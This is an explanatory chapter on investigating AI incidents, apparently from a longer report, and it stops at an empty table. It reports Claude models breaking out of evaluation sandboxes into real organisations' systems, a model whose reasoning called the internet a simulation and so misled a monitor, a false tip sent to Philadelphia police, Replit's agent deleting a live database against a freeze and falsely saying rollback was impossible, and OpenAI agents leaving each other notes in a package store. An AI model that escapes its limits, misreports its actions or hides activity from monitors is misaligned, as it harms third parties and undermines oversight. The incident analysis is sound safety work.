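The most detailed public account of such a search is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It describes a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar. In these evaluations, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, usually on a network with no internet connection.

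The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500, and four of the six affected the same organisation. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its report had not noticed the break-ins. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the evaluations, had known about the misconfiguration.

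Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling finds rare problems less reliably than common ones. A company that reviewed one run in 100 at random would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six runs (1 − 0.99⁶).

To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic relied in July on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for the relevant records. The agent missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One transcript, from January 2026, showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into outside systems, which brought the number of incidents to four. This incident was the oldest but the last to be found, because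 the search had left its transcript off the list for review.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs of agents launched by other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

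### What "nothing further found" establishes

This result is decent evidence that the searched records do not contain many more break-ins like the four. The scan found all four known incidents again, and a scan that catches only half of such incidents would do that 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But four incidents make a small test, and a scan that catches 80% would still find all four only 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents beforehand, so it could have designed the scan around them, even unintentionally. A harder test would be for a separate team to plant invented incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds.

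The result covers only transcripts that Anthropic kept and included, and only actions that left a trace of internet access in the text. It also depends on the judgement of the model that did the second review, and a model can be misled by another model's reasoning. Anthropic tested this weakness on a different monitor, which reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact. In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while its written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. The monitor accepted that description, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

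Removing the reasoning would not always help. In another incident, an internal research model wrote that it had noticed the harm it was causing, and without that remark the monitor would probably have caught nothing. A company could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and read whatever either pass flags. The two passes would miss different incidents, though running both would produce more false flags.

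A search limited to serious harm can also overlook near misses. In August, Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations to look for faults in its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, whether or not those faults had led to harm. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

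A month after the September result, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four more kinds of behaviour. Claude models had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites;
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for them.

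Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. They therefore do not contradict the September result, which covered only incidents of similar or worse severity.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked for information about an unsolved homicide. Claude Haiku 4.5 came across it because Anthropic had given the model the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator. The model's instructions did not forbid it to submit forms, though they did forbid it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data,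 buy anything or submit anything destructive.

The model sent the tip on July 18. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their own records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though by these dates it lasted 81 days. Both organisations had a record of the event throughout, but neither had noticed it.

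The spam marking makes this a near miss, at least for the homicide investigation. A search for break-ins would probably have missed it, because the model used a public form as any visitor could. To find it, someone would have had to think of searching for cases where a model sends a public authority something untrue. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

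The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* draws attention to a legal consequence of such delays. Duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and Anthropic's searches show how expensive it can be to find out. This discourages companies from searching thoroughly, because doing so brings reporting duties and hostile headlines that a competitor can avoid by searching less. A legal duty to search at regular intervals would reduce that competitor's advantage, though regulators would have to define what counts as a search.

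### What people notice and monitors miss

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice failures before automated monitors do. They analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft recorded in its generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of them (the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite), compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

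This was partly because the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different ones for every 100 incidents they reported, compared with 74 in other services. Some failures are also hard for a monitor to recognise. When a model returns a poor or inappropriate answer, the service is running normally and every technical measurement may look fine, so users are often the ones who report the problem.

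A smaller share of people's reports were also false alarms, about 6.6% compared with 11.0% for monitors. Both shares are far lower than in the transcript example, probably because a failing service gives a clearer signal. For example, one of Microsoft's monitors raises an alert when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. However, monitors' alerts went to the right team at the first attempt somewhat more often, and engineers resolved those incidents faster.

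The study is a weak guide to how well monitors detect dangerous actions by agents. It covers one company, the data end in early 2024, and most of the serious incidents were slow services or failed deployments. The database also contains only incidents that a person or a monitor detected. Monitors found 61.7% of those, but if one incident in five went undetected, monitors found only about 49% of all incidents.

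### Estimating what two searches missed

Comparing two searches of the same records can give a rough count of the events that neither found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose one search of a company's transcripts finds 40 near misses. A second search, run separately, finds 30, and 12 of these are among the first 40. The second search therefore caught 12 of 40 events known to exist, which suggests a recall of 30%. If its 30 finds are 30% of all the near misses, there are about 100 in total. As a formula,

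N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

where N is the total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the two searches found, and m is the number that appears in both. The searches found 58 different events between them (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain unseen.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 150 with eight events in common and 75 with 16. A standard 95% interval for the original numbers runs from roughly 65 to 130. People also have to confirm every event before counting it. Two searches seldom produce the same false positive, so unconfirmed flags raise n₁ and n₂ much more than m.

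A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the searches are independent, meaning that an event found by the first search is no likelier than any other to turn up in the second. But some events are easy for both searches to find. For example, a company might have 100 near misses, half of them obvious, such as a command to delete a whole database, and half of them subtle, such as a series of ordinary-looking steps that adds up to something dangerous. Each search catches 80% of the obvious events and 10% of the subtle ones, so each finds 45. On average, 32.5 events turn up in both searches, nearly all of them obvious, and the formula gives a total of about 62. The company would conclude that it had about five near misses left to find, when it really had more than 40.

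The estimate is too low because nearly all the events found by both searches are obvious ones. The second search catches 72% of the events the first one found but only 45% of all events, so the overlap overstates its recall. Events that neither search can detect do not affect the estimate, whether there are ten of them or 10,000. If one search is good at finding deletions and the other at finding false statements, the overlap will be small and the estimate will be too high.

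The formula can give a reassuring estimate even when its assumptions fail, as Anthropic's figures show. The July search found three incidents and the September scan found the same three plus one more, so the estimated total is four (3 × 4 / 3), which would mean that none remain undiscovered. But the counts are very small, Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the second scan, and both searches looked for internet access. The July search also could not have found the January incident, because that incident's transcript was not among those searched.

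It helps if the second search differs as much as possible from the first. If the first covers transcripts, the second could cover complaints from outside organisations or network logs, which Anthropic said that it and Irregular could have reviewed more thoroughly. A network log records a connection to a real company even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. When both searches rely on the same signs or the same reviewing model, the company should treat the resulting estimate as a minimum. Microsoft's incident data can't be used for such an estimate, because the study assigns each incident either to people or to a monitor and doesn't show which incidents both found.

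## From a timeline to a list of possible causes

After building a timeline, investigators list the conditions that might have caused the failure. Safety engineers have several methods for making this list, and the choice of method affects what ends up on it. This can be seen in a failure from July 2025, when a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database.

### What happened at Replit

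The customer was Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He had been using the agent for nine days to build a web app around a database of business contacts. According to an article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code and later found the records erased. LatestLY reprinted the posts that Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then wrote on X. Masad confirmed that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database." A production database holds the live data, and developers normally test changes on a separate development copy.

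The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible, but he later posted that "the rollback did work". Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin did it manually, while the article quoted in the blog post credits Replit. The OECD's catalogue entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which an AI system wrote, mentions "permanent data loss", but Lemkin's posts contradict this. The deletion therefore counts as an incident, while the permanent loss of the records, which was avoided, counts as a near miss.

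Much of the rest comes from the agent. Fortune reported that when Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands, panicked at empty query results and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. Its answers were unreliable on at least one important point, the rollback. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", according to Tom's Hardware, though Lemkin had been working with it for nine days. Investigators can treat the deletion, the freeze and the agent's access to live data as established, but the only evidence of panic is a language model's explanation of its own actions.

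Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. NDTV reported that he also promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit chose these fixes before it had finished its analysis.

### Five whys

The simplest method, which Toyota made famous, is to ask why the failure happened, then why that answer was true, and so on about five times. For the Replit case, the chain might begin like this:

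1. Why did the records disappear? The agent deleted them from the production database.
2. Why was it able to? An agent working in development had access to live data.
3. Why did it have access? Replit did not yet separate the two databases automatically.

Only someone inside Replit could answer the next question, which is why the company had released the agent without that separation.

Another analyst could ask why the agent deleted anything during a freeze. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction in the conversation, because Replit did not yet offer a planning-only mode. A third might ask why Lemkin thought the data was permanently lost, and find that the agent had told him so. All three chains are reasonable, but each leads to a different one of Masad's fixes, so an analyst who followed only one would probably have recommended only one fix.

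The weakness is that each "why" gets a single answer. *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* quotes a critic who points out that the method assumes every symptom has one sufficient cause. The analyst also decides where to stop, so Nancy Leveson's warning about familiar or easily fixed events applies here too. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026), a talk about an incident at Google Maps, adds other bad reasons for stopping. These can include that the event offers a simple explanation, that the information has run out, that the chain has reached a human decision and is hard to trace further, or that the stopping point is politically convenient.

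The blog Entropic Thoughts describes an analysis that ended when someone found that two settings were incompatible and declared this the root cause. Nobody asked why a person had turned both settings on, or why the system allowed it.

### Fault trees

An analyst who allows several answers to each "why" ends up with a tree. In a fault tree, the failure is at the top and its possible causes branch out below, joined by gates. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it must happen to cause the one above it, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

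Here is a small tree for the permanent loss of a customer's data, with invented probabilities for a single project:

- The customer loses the data for good (AND)
  - The agent issues a destructive command: 2%
  - The command reaches the production database: 100%, because nothing separates the databases
  - Nobody restores the data (OR)
    - The backup fails: 5%
    - The user believes that no backup exists and never tries it: 20%

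If the events are independent, the probabilities under an AND gate multiply. The probability for an OR gate is one minus the chance that none of the events happens. The chance that nobody restores the data is therefore 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%, and the chance of permanent loss is 0.02 × 1 × 0.24 = 0.48%, or 4.8 in 1,000 projects.

The tree also allows the analyst to compare fixes:

| Change | Permanent losses per 1,000 projects |
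|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| Backups never fail | 4.0 |
| Users always know that they can restore the data | 1.0 |
| Separate databases, with one destructive command in 100 still getting through | 0.05 |

With these numbers, perfecting the backups would achieve little, because most permanent losses come from users who never try them. The five whys method would not have revealed this.

But the independence assumption is often wrong. In the Replit case, the agent that deleted the data also told the user that recovery was impossible. Suppose users wrongly give up on a backup 20% of the time in general, but 80% of the time when they ask an agent that has just deleted their data. The rate of permanent loss rises to 16.2 per 1,000, more than three times the original estimate.

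Fault trees work best for events that either happen or don't. The analyst can add a box for "Replit released the agent too early", but would struggle to say exactly when that is true or to give it a probability. The calculation also covers only what the analyst thought to include. Someone who had not heard about the agent's false statement might have drawn the tree without that branch and put the loss rate at 1.0 per 1,000.

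### HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, makes it harder to overlook management. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation accidents, and analysts use it to look for causes at four levels. The Replit case offers candidates at each level:

| Level | Candidate causes in the Replit case |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The agent deleted live data during a freeze |
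| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Live data within the agent's reach; empty query results, if the agent's account is right |
| Unsafe supervision | Nobody had to approve the command before it ran |
| Organisational influences | Replit offered the agent before separating the databases |

An empty row shows the analyst where to look for more evidence. The bottom row here contains very little because the public statements don't explain how Replit made that decision. An investigator with access to the company would ask who knew about the risk, whether anyone had proposed separate databases, and what took priority over them.

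HFACS fits AI agents awkwardly in two ways. First, it divides unsafe acts into errors and violations, which are deliberate departures from the rules. The agent wrote that it had "violated explicit instructions", but it could have written this even if the freeze instruction had been missing from its input when it issued the command. An analyst who relied on that statement might well classify the deletion as a violation without knowing whether it was deliberate. Second, the supervision level assumes a chain of command like an airline's or a squadron's, but Lemkin gave the agent its instructions while Replit controlled what it was able to do.

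The four levels are also only categories, so an analyst can fill in all of them without explaining how a decision at the top led to the deletion.

### CAST

Leveson's method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), is meant to supply those connections. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, teams or machines. Each controller acts on something below it and receives feedback about the result. The analyst then asks what each controller should have done to keep the system safe, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given the information it had.

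In his talk, Barroso analyses one incident twice, first by looking for root causes and then with CAST. Google Maps had imported a US census dataset in which some city names had an official suffix, so Indianapolis appeared as "Indianapolis city (balance)". Google's specialists had checked only some states and missed the ones with bad names.

The first analysis found two root causes: the evaluation tool could not detect incorrect names, and the import policy did not specify how to choose states for checking. The second cause is plausible. If six of the 50 states have incorrect names, a random check of four states will miss all six 59% of the time.

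With CAST, Barroso also asked why the import team had kept such a policy. Earlier datasets had been uniform, so problems had not clustered in particular states, and the team believed that its existing checks would catch anything. It had never imported city information from the census. He then examined why the engineers took so long to undo the import. They didn't think a rollback was necessary, because they were unsure how large the problem was and responsibility was split between them and the import team. The two root causes did not explain this slow response, so fixing them would not have made it faster.

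This is one incident, presented by someone who favours CAST, and a more thorough search for root causes might also have found the slow rollback. Barroso does not report whether the extra findings prevented later incidents.

In the Replit case, the controllers are Replit, Lemkin and the agent. Lemkin tried to control the agent by instructing it to freeze. He seems to have expected this to prevent changes, but the system evidently did not enforce it. His feedback came at least partly from the agent, including the false statement that rollback was impossible. The Stack blames much of the uproar on Lemkin for accepting that statement. An analyst using CAST would instead ask why a customer whose agent had just malfunctioned had to rely on the same agent for information about his backups. One possible fix is for the platform itself to display the available backups, whatever the agent writes.

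A CAST analyst would have to interview Replit's staff to explain why the company's decisions made sense at the time. The agent cannot give comparable testimony, so the analyst would have to reconstruct the information it had from the text it received. CAST also provides no probabilities, so an organisation may end up with twenty contributing factors and no indication of which to address first.

### A framework for AI agents

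The framework of Ezell and colleagues fits more closely. It takes the idea of a chain of causes from HFACS and similar methods. Its three groups are system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors come last in the chain because they arise from the other two.

The most useful part is that the framework links possible causes to the records that could confirm them or rule them out. Some records help with only one kind of cause. Users' prompts, for example, mainly shed light on contextual factors, and logs of changes to the software on system factors. The model's written reasoning, responses and actions can help with all three. The framework could be applied to the Replit case as follows:

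| Possible cause | Type | Records needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's standing instructions gave too little weight to a freeze | System | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its change log |
| The software around the model dropped the freeze instruction from its input | System | Logs of that software, and the full input at the step before the deletion |
| The agent had more access than its task required | Contextual | The agent's permissions and how it obtained them |
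| Lemkin's instruction was ambiguous | Contextual | His complete prompts |
| The agent misread empty query results as a fault | Cognitive | The queries, their results and the written reasoning |
| The agent stated that rollback was impossible without checking | Cognitive | The rollback instructions it had received, and any attempt to use the tool |

Few of these records are usually public. Lemkin posted screenshots of his conversation with the agent, which is more evidence than most victims of an AI failure can provide, but the screenshots don't show the system prompt, the permissions or the change log. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases generally lack activity logs, system details and information about tools.

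Even official disclosures can leave out the information needed to identify a cause. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but outsiders can't tell from the public advisories whether the model failed to recognise the hidden text as an attacker's or recognised it and complied anyway. The first failure would call for a better way of marking untrusted text, and the second for changes to how the model treats marked text.

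### How far analysts agree

If the method influences the result, two competent analysts may produce different lists from the same evidence. *Learning from safety science* (2023) makes this argument about cybersecurity, where "what you look for is what you find". An analyst who looks for a technical root cause will probably recommend a technical fix, while a sociologist studying the same incident might blame the organisation's culture. Barroso's two analyses illustrate the point, although the same person did both. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

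People can disagree even about where an agent's run went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human labels for the decisive step as costly and "often ambiguous", partly because identifying that step may take considerable expertise in the task.

An organisation can measure agreement among its own investigators by giving two of them the same evidence separately. The raw percentage of matching answers can be misleading, because some answers match by chance. Suppose two analysts sort the same factors into the four HFACS levels, and each puts 70% of them under unsafe acts and 10% under each of the other levels. They would agree on 52% of the factors even if they sorted at random (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

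κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the analysts agree on 60% of the factors and would agree on 52% by chance, kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A manager who heard only the 60% figure would think the analysis much more reliable than it is.

Analysts with the same training can make the same mistake, so high agreement between them wouldn't prove them right. If they disagree a lot, the organisation should not base an expensive fix on one analyst's list.

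### Language models as analysts

Language models can draw up such lists quickly. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) proposed using them to read incident reports and infer possible causes, an approach that Sidhu and colleagues describe as fault-tree analysis. Mylius presents it as a way to gather data on the causes of many past incidents, as long as users keep its shortcomings in mind. One shortcoming is that several reports can repeat a single source. Several articles on the Replit case mention the agent's "panic", and a model reading them might take the repetition for confirmation, even though they all got it from the agent itself.

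Researchers have tested models on the simpler task of finding the step where an agent's run went wrong. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

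The models in that test, including OpenAI's o1, are now old, and newer ones probably do better. Researchers have also made the task easier. In one system, AgentRx, a model first writes rules that a correct run should obey, then checks each step against them (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). But *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) still calls model judges expensive and potentially unreliable on long runs.

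Models do much better at diagnosing faults in cloud software, where researchers can introduce a fault deliberately and so know the right answer. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven models on two simulated applications. The best root-cause diagnosis scores were 0.78 on one and 0.68 on the other. But in about three cases out of ten, OpenAI's GPT-5 named the correct cause without gathering the evidence needed to confirm it.

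Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, found a similar gap in 5,000 diagnostic runs. The agents had to name the service where a fault began and reconstruct how it spread to the service that raised the alarm. Even when the agents named the source correctly, they found it harder to work out how the fault had spread than to list the services it had reached. In one failed run, the agent reached the faulty service but didn't look at its measurements, then went back to the symptom and blamed the service showing it.

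Lu and colleagues found that the agents made wrong diagnoses because they overlooked or misread evidence, or because they reasoned without evidence. They then built a prototype with one component to keep the agent's reasoning based on the evidence and another to verify its conclusions. The prototype raised the share of correct diagnoses by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points, depending on the configuration. At least some of these mistakes can therefore be avoided without a better model.

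Real incidents are messier, since nobody knows the answer in advance and there may be several causes. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's Claude models running, describes using Claude to investigate incidents and calls it superhuman at gathering signals. On New Year's Eve, he asked it about a burst of server errors. It found that about 200 accounts were sending requests with exactly 22 images, and that these accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same way. It concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug.

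Claude was much worse at telling causes from coincidences. When Anthropic's servers lose a cache of stored computations, they have to redo the work, so requests appear to double just as errors begin. Claude kept concluding that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He could add the right explanation to Claude's instructions, but he expects it would still confuse correlation with causation in other situations. He also finds Claude too quick to settle on a single root cause when it drafts postmortems. His team now has Claude insert a "todo" for a human wherever it is unsure, and they don't treat a postmortem as official until people have resolved every todo.

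Models are more useful when someone can easily check their suggestions. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer asks why about 44 automated tests have stopped running, and Claude finds that they disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. The timing alone proves little, but an engineer can switch the feature off and see whether the tests come back.

### Candidates, not findings

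None of these methods can show that a candidate cause produced the failure. Ezell and colleagues say that their framework "generates hypotheses". Analysts can narrow the list with counterfactuals, as the handbook chapter *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* describes, but each counterfactual is also a hypothesis until they check it.

In Barroso's example, managers might have overridden a failed evaluation, so Google might have published the dataset even if the specialists had noticed the misnamed cities. It seems obvious that noticing them would have prevented publication, but that assumes a failed evaluation would have been enough to stop it. Investigators would have to find out whether managers could override one, and whether they ever had.

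Some of the possible causes in the Replit case would be easy to test. To check whether separate databases would have prevented the deletion, an engineer could run a harmless command from the development side and see if it reaches live data. Testing whether empty query results triggered the deletion would take much more work, because Replit would need the original transcript and the same version of the agent, and would have to run the agent many times with and without the empty results. Until someone does that, "the agent panicked" belongs on the list of possible causes, along with "the freeze instruction never reached the model."

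## How knowing the outcome distorts the analysis

Investigators nearly always know how an event ended before they start listing its causes, and this affects what they put on the list. The Stack blamed Jason Lemkin for believing the Replit agent when it told him a rollback was impossible. When The Stack blamed him, it was public knowledge that the rollback had worked, but Lemkin didn't know that when he read the agent's message.

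Psychologists distinguish two errors. Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In the invented case of the misnamed database table, a reviewer with hindsight bias would think that an agent with an engineer's credentials had always been likely to delete live orders. A reviewer with outcome bias might accept that the risk was one in 1,000, but still judge the engineer more harshly for lending the credentials if the firm lost the orders than if a colleague's confirmation setting saved them. Outcome bias also leads people to count near misses as successes.

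### The founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group saw four possible endings and estimated how likely each had been. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading the account with an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as true. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of them got a false one.

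In one version of Fischhoff's experiment, students who had not learned the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and students who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, students who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

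Fischhoff then told new groups the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it, which was not significantly less than the earlier increase. When he asked students to guess the answers of others who didn't know the ending, the increase was 8.7 points. This is a problem for any investigator who promises to set the outcome aside, because Fischhoff's students tried to do so and mostly failed.

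Later studies suggest that the effect is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome would rate it as more predictable than about 65% of people who don't know it. In *The hindsight bias* (1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham reported a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size.

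FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's own study and two failures. Chen and others succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, repeating the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome. Seda and others failed in 2025 and concluded that the original had low replicability. The meta-analyses deserve more weight than this tally because they cover many more studies, but neither suggests that hindsight overwhelms every reviewer.

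To isolate outcome bias, researchers have to keep the probabilities fixed. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, fixed them by telling people the odds. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated this and 14 other medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The decision to operate scored 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

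Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account, and seven said no. Four said they had not, but all four showed the bias in their ratings. Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the effect again.

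Knowing the outcome also affects professional reviewers' judgments. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases where an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate by 31 percentage points, while changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points.

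These reviewers did not know the odds of an injury, so a permanent injury could have made the danger look more obvious, made the same care look worse, or both. Reviewers of AI incidents should expect a similar effect, because luck often determines how bad an incident becomes. If detectives had spent a week on the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, reviewers would probably judge Anthropic's monitoring more harshly, even though the monitoring would have been the same.

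### How the bias enters a postmortem

Postmortems work backwards from a failure, and Fischhoff suggests that people who do this can lose sight of how things might have gone differently. He compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could get lost.

Roese and Vohs's review of the research, *Hindsight Bias* (2012), reports that the better the story about an event, the greater the bias. It draws on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people thinking about the future accept that many causes can lead to many outcomes, but when they look back, they concentrate on the one outcome that occurred and tend to assume that its cause or causes could have led only to that outcome. People with hindsight bias also tend to stop searching for causes early, and the first explanation that occurs to them is often something a person did.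 That may partly explain why, according to the chapter "Hindsight Bias" in *Behind Human Error*, investigators of large complex systems typically attribute more than 70% of critical incidents to human error.

Root-cause analysis depends on counterfactuals, but they can strengthen hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs explain that people see an outcome as less inevitable when they simply imagine a different ending, but as more inevitable when the counterfactual supplies a satisfying cause. For example, thinking "the run could have ended harmlessly" reminds a reviewer that the accident was uncertain, while thinking "if the engineer had stopped the run, there would have been no accident" makes the accident look like the natural result of one person's choice.

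Postmortems often express the bias in the phrase "should have noticed". Whoever writes this is claiming that the information existed, that it reached the person, and that it stood out from everything else that person was dealing with. Investigators can check the first two claims in logs and messages. The third is much harder to check, because knowing the outcome changes which facts seem relevant, as it did for Fischhoff's students. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor. She wrote that a signal is always crystal clear after the event, but beforehand "it is obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

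### One alert in a thousand

Suppose a company's security monitor raises 1,000 similar alerts a month about its AI agents. Staff look at each one and let the agent continue. One month, an agent causes an accident a few hours after an alert.

The investigators find that alert at once because they search the hours before the accident. It seems decisive in hindsight because it describes the agent involved in the accident doing something suspicious, and somebody closed it. When it arrived, it was one of 1,000 alerts, only one of which would precede an accident, so based on the information in the alert alone, the chance of an accident was 0.1%.

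The founding experiments on hindsight bias don't fully explain why a 0.1% risk later looks like an obvious warning. In Fischhoff's study, learning the outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, which would raise 0.1% only to 0.2%. The effect was larger for less likely outcomes, but even the least likely started at about 6%, so nobody can tell from his data how people treat much rarer events. In a postmortem, most of the distortion probably comes from a more basic mistake, which is leaving the other 999 alerts out of the document, so that readers can't compare them with the one that preceded the failure.

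But a low probability doesn't prove that staff were right to continue. If pausing an agent costs $500, pausing it after every alert costs $500,000 a month. That is worth paying if it prevents an accident costing $5 million, but not if the accident would cost $50,000. A company that has never made this calculation can't defend its staff by saying the alert was probably harmless. Staff who pause every time will also look overcautious 999 times out of 1,000, so they need a rule that protects them from outcome bias when an alert proves harmless.

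The alert that preceded the accident may also have differed from the rest. If only five of the 1,000 alerts involved an agent that had obtained an administrator's password, and this alert was one of them, the chance of an accident given that detail was one in five. Staff who ignored the detail would have made a much worse decision than the 0.1% figure suggests.

Investigators have to be careful about which details they use, because with enough of them any alert looks unique. If each of 1,000 alerts has ten yes-or-no features, each as likely to be present as absent, on average only about one of the other 999 will match the alert that preceded the accident on all ten (999 ÷ 2¹⁰). A detail supports criticism of the staff if they could have seen it and had some reason, before the accident, to consider it dangerous.

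### OpenAI's early warnings

The same questions apply to what OpenAI's staff saw before July 2026, when its models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The following month, OpenAI published a technical report that covered the intrusion and earlier signs of trouble.

Several of these signs involved Artifactory, a store of software packages that the agents could reach from their test environments. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another there, and the notes became an improvised message board. The table separates what staff saw at each point from what they had not yet discovered or shared.

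| Date | What staff saw and did | What they had yet to discover or share |
|---|---|---|
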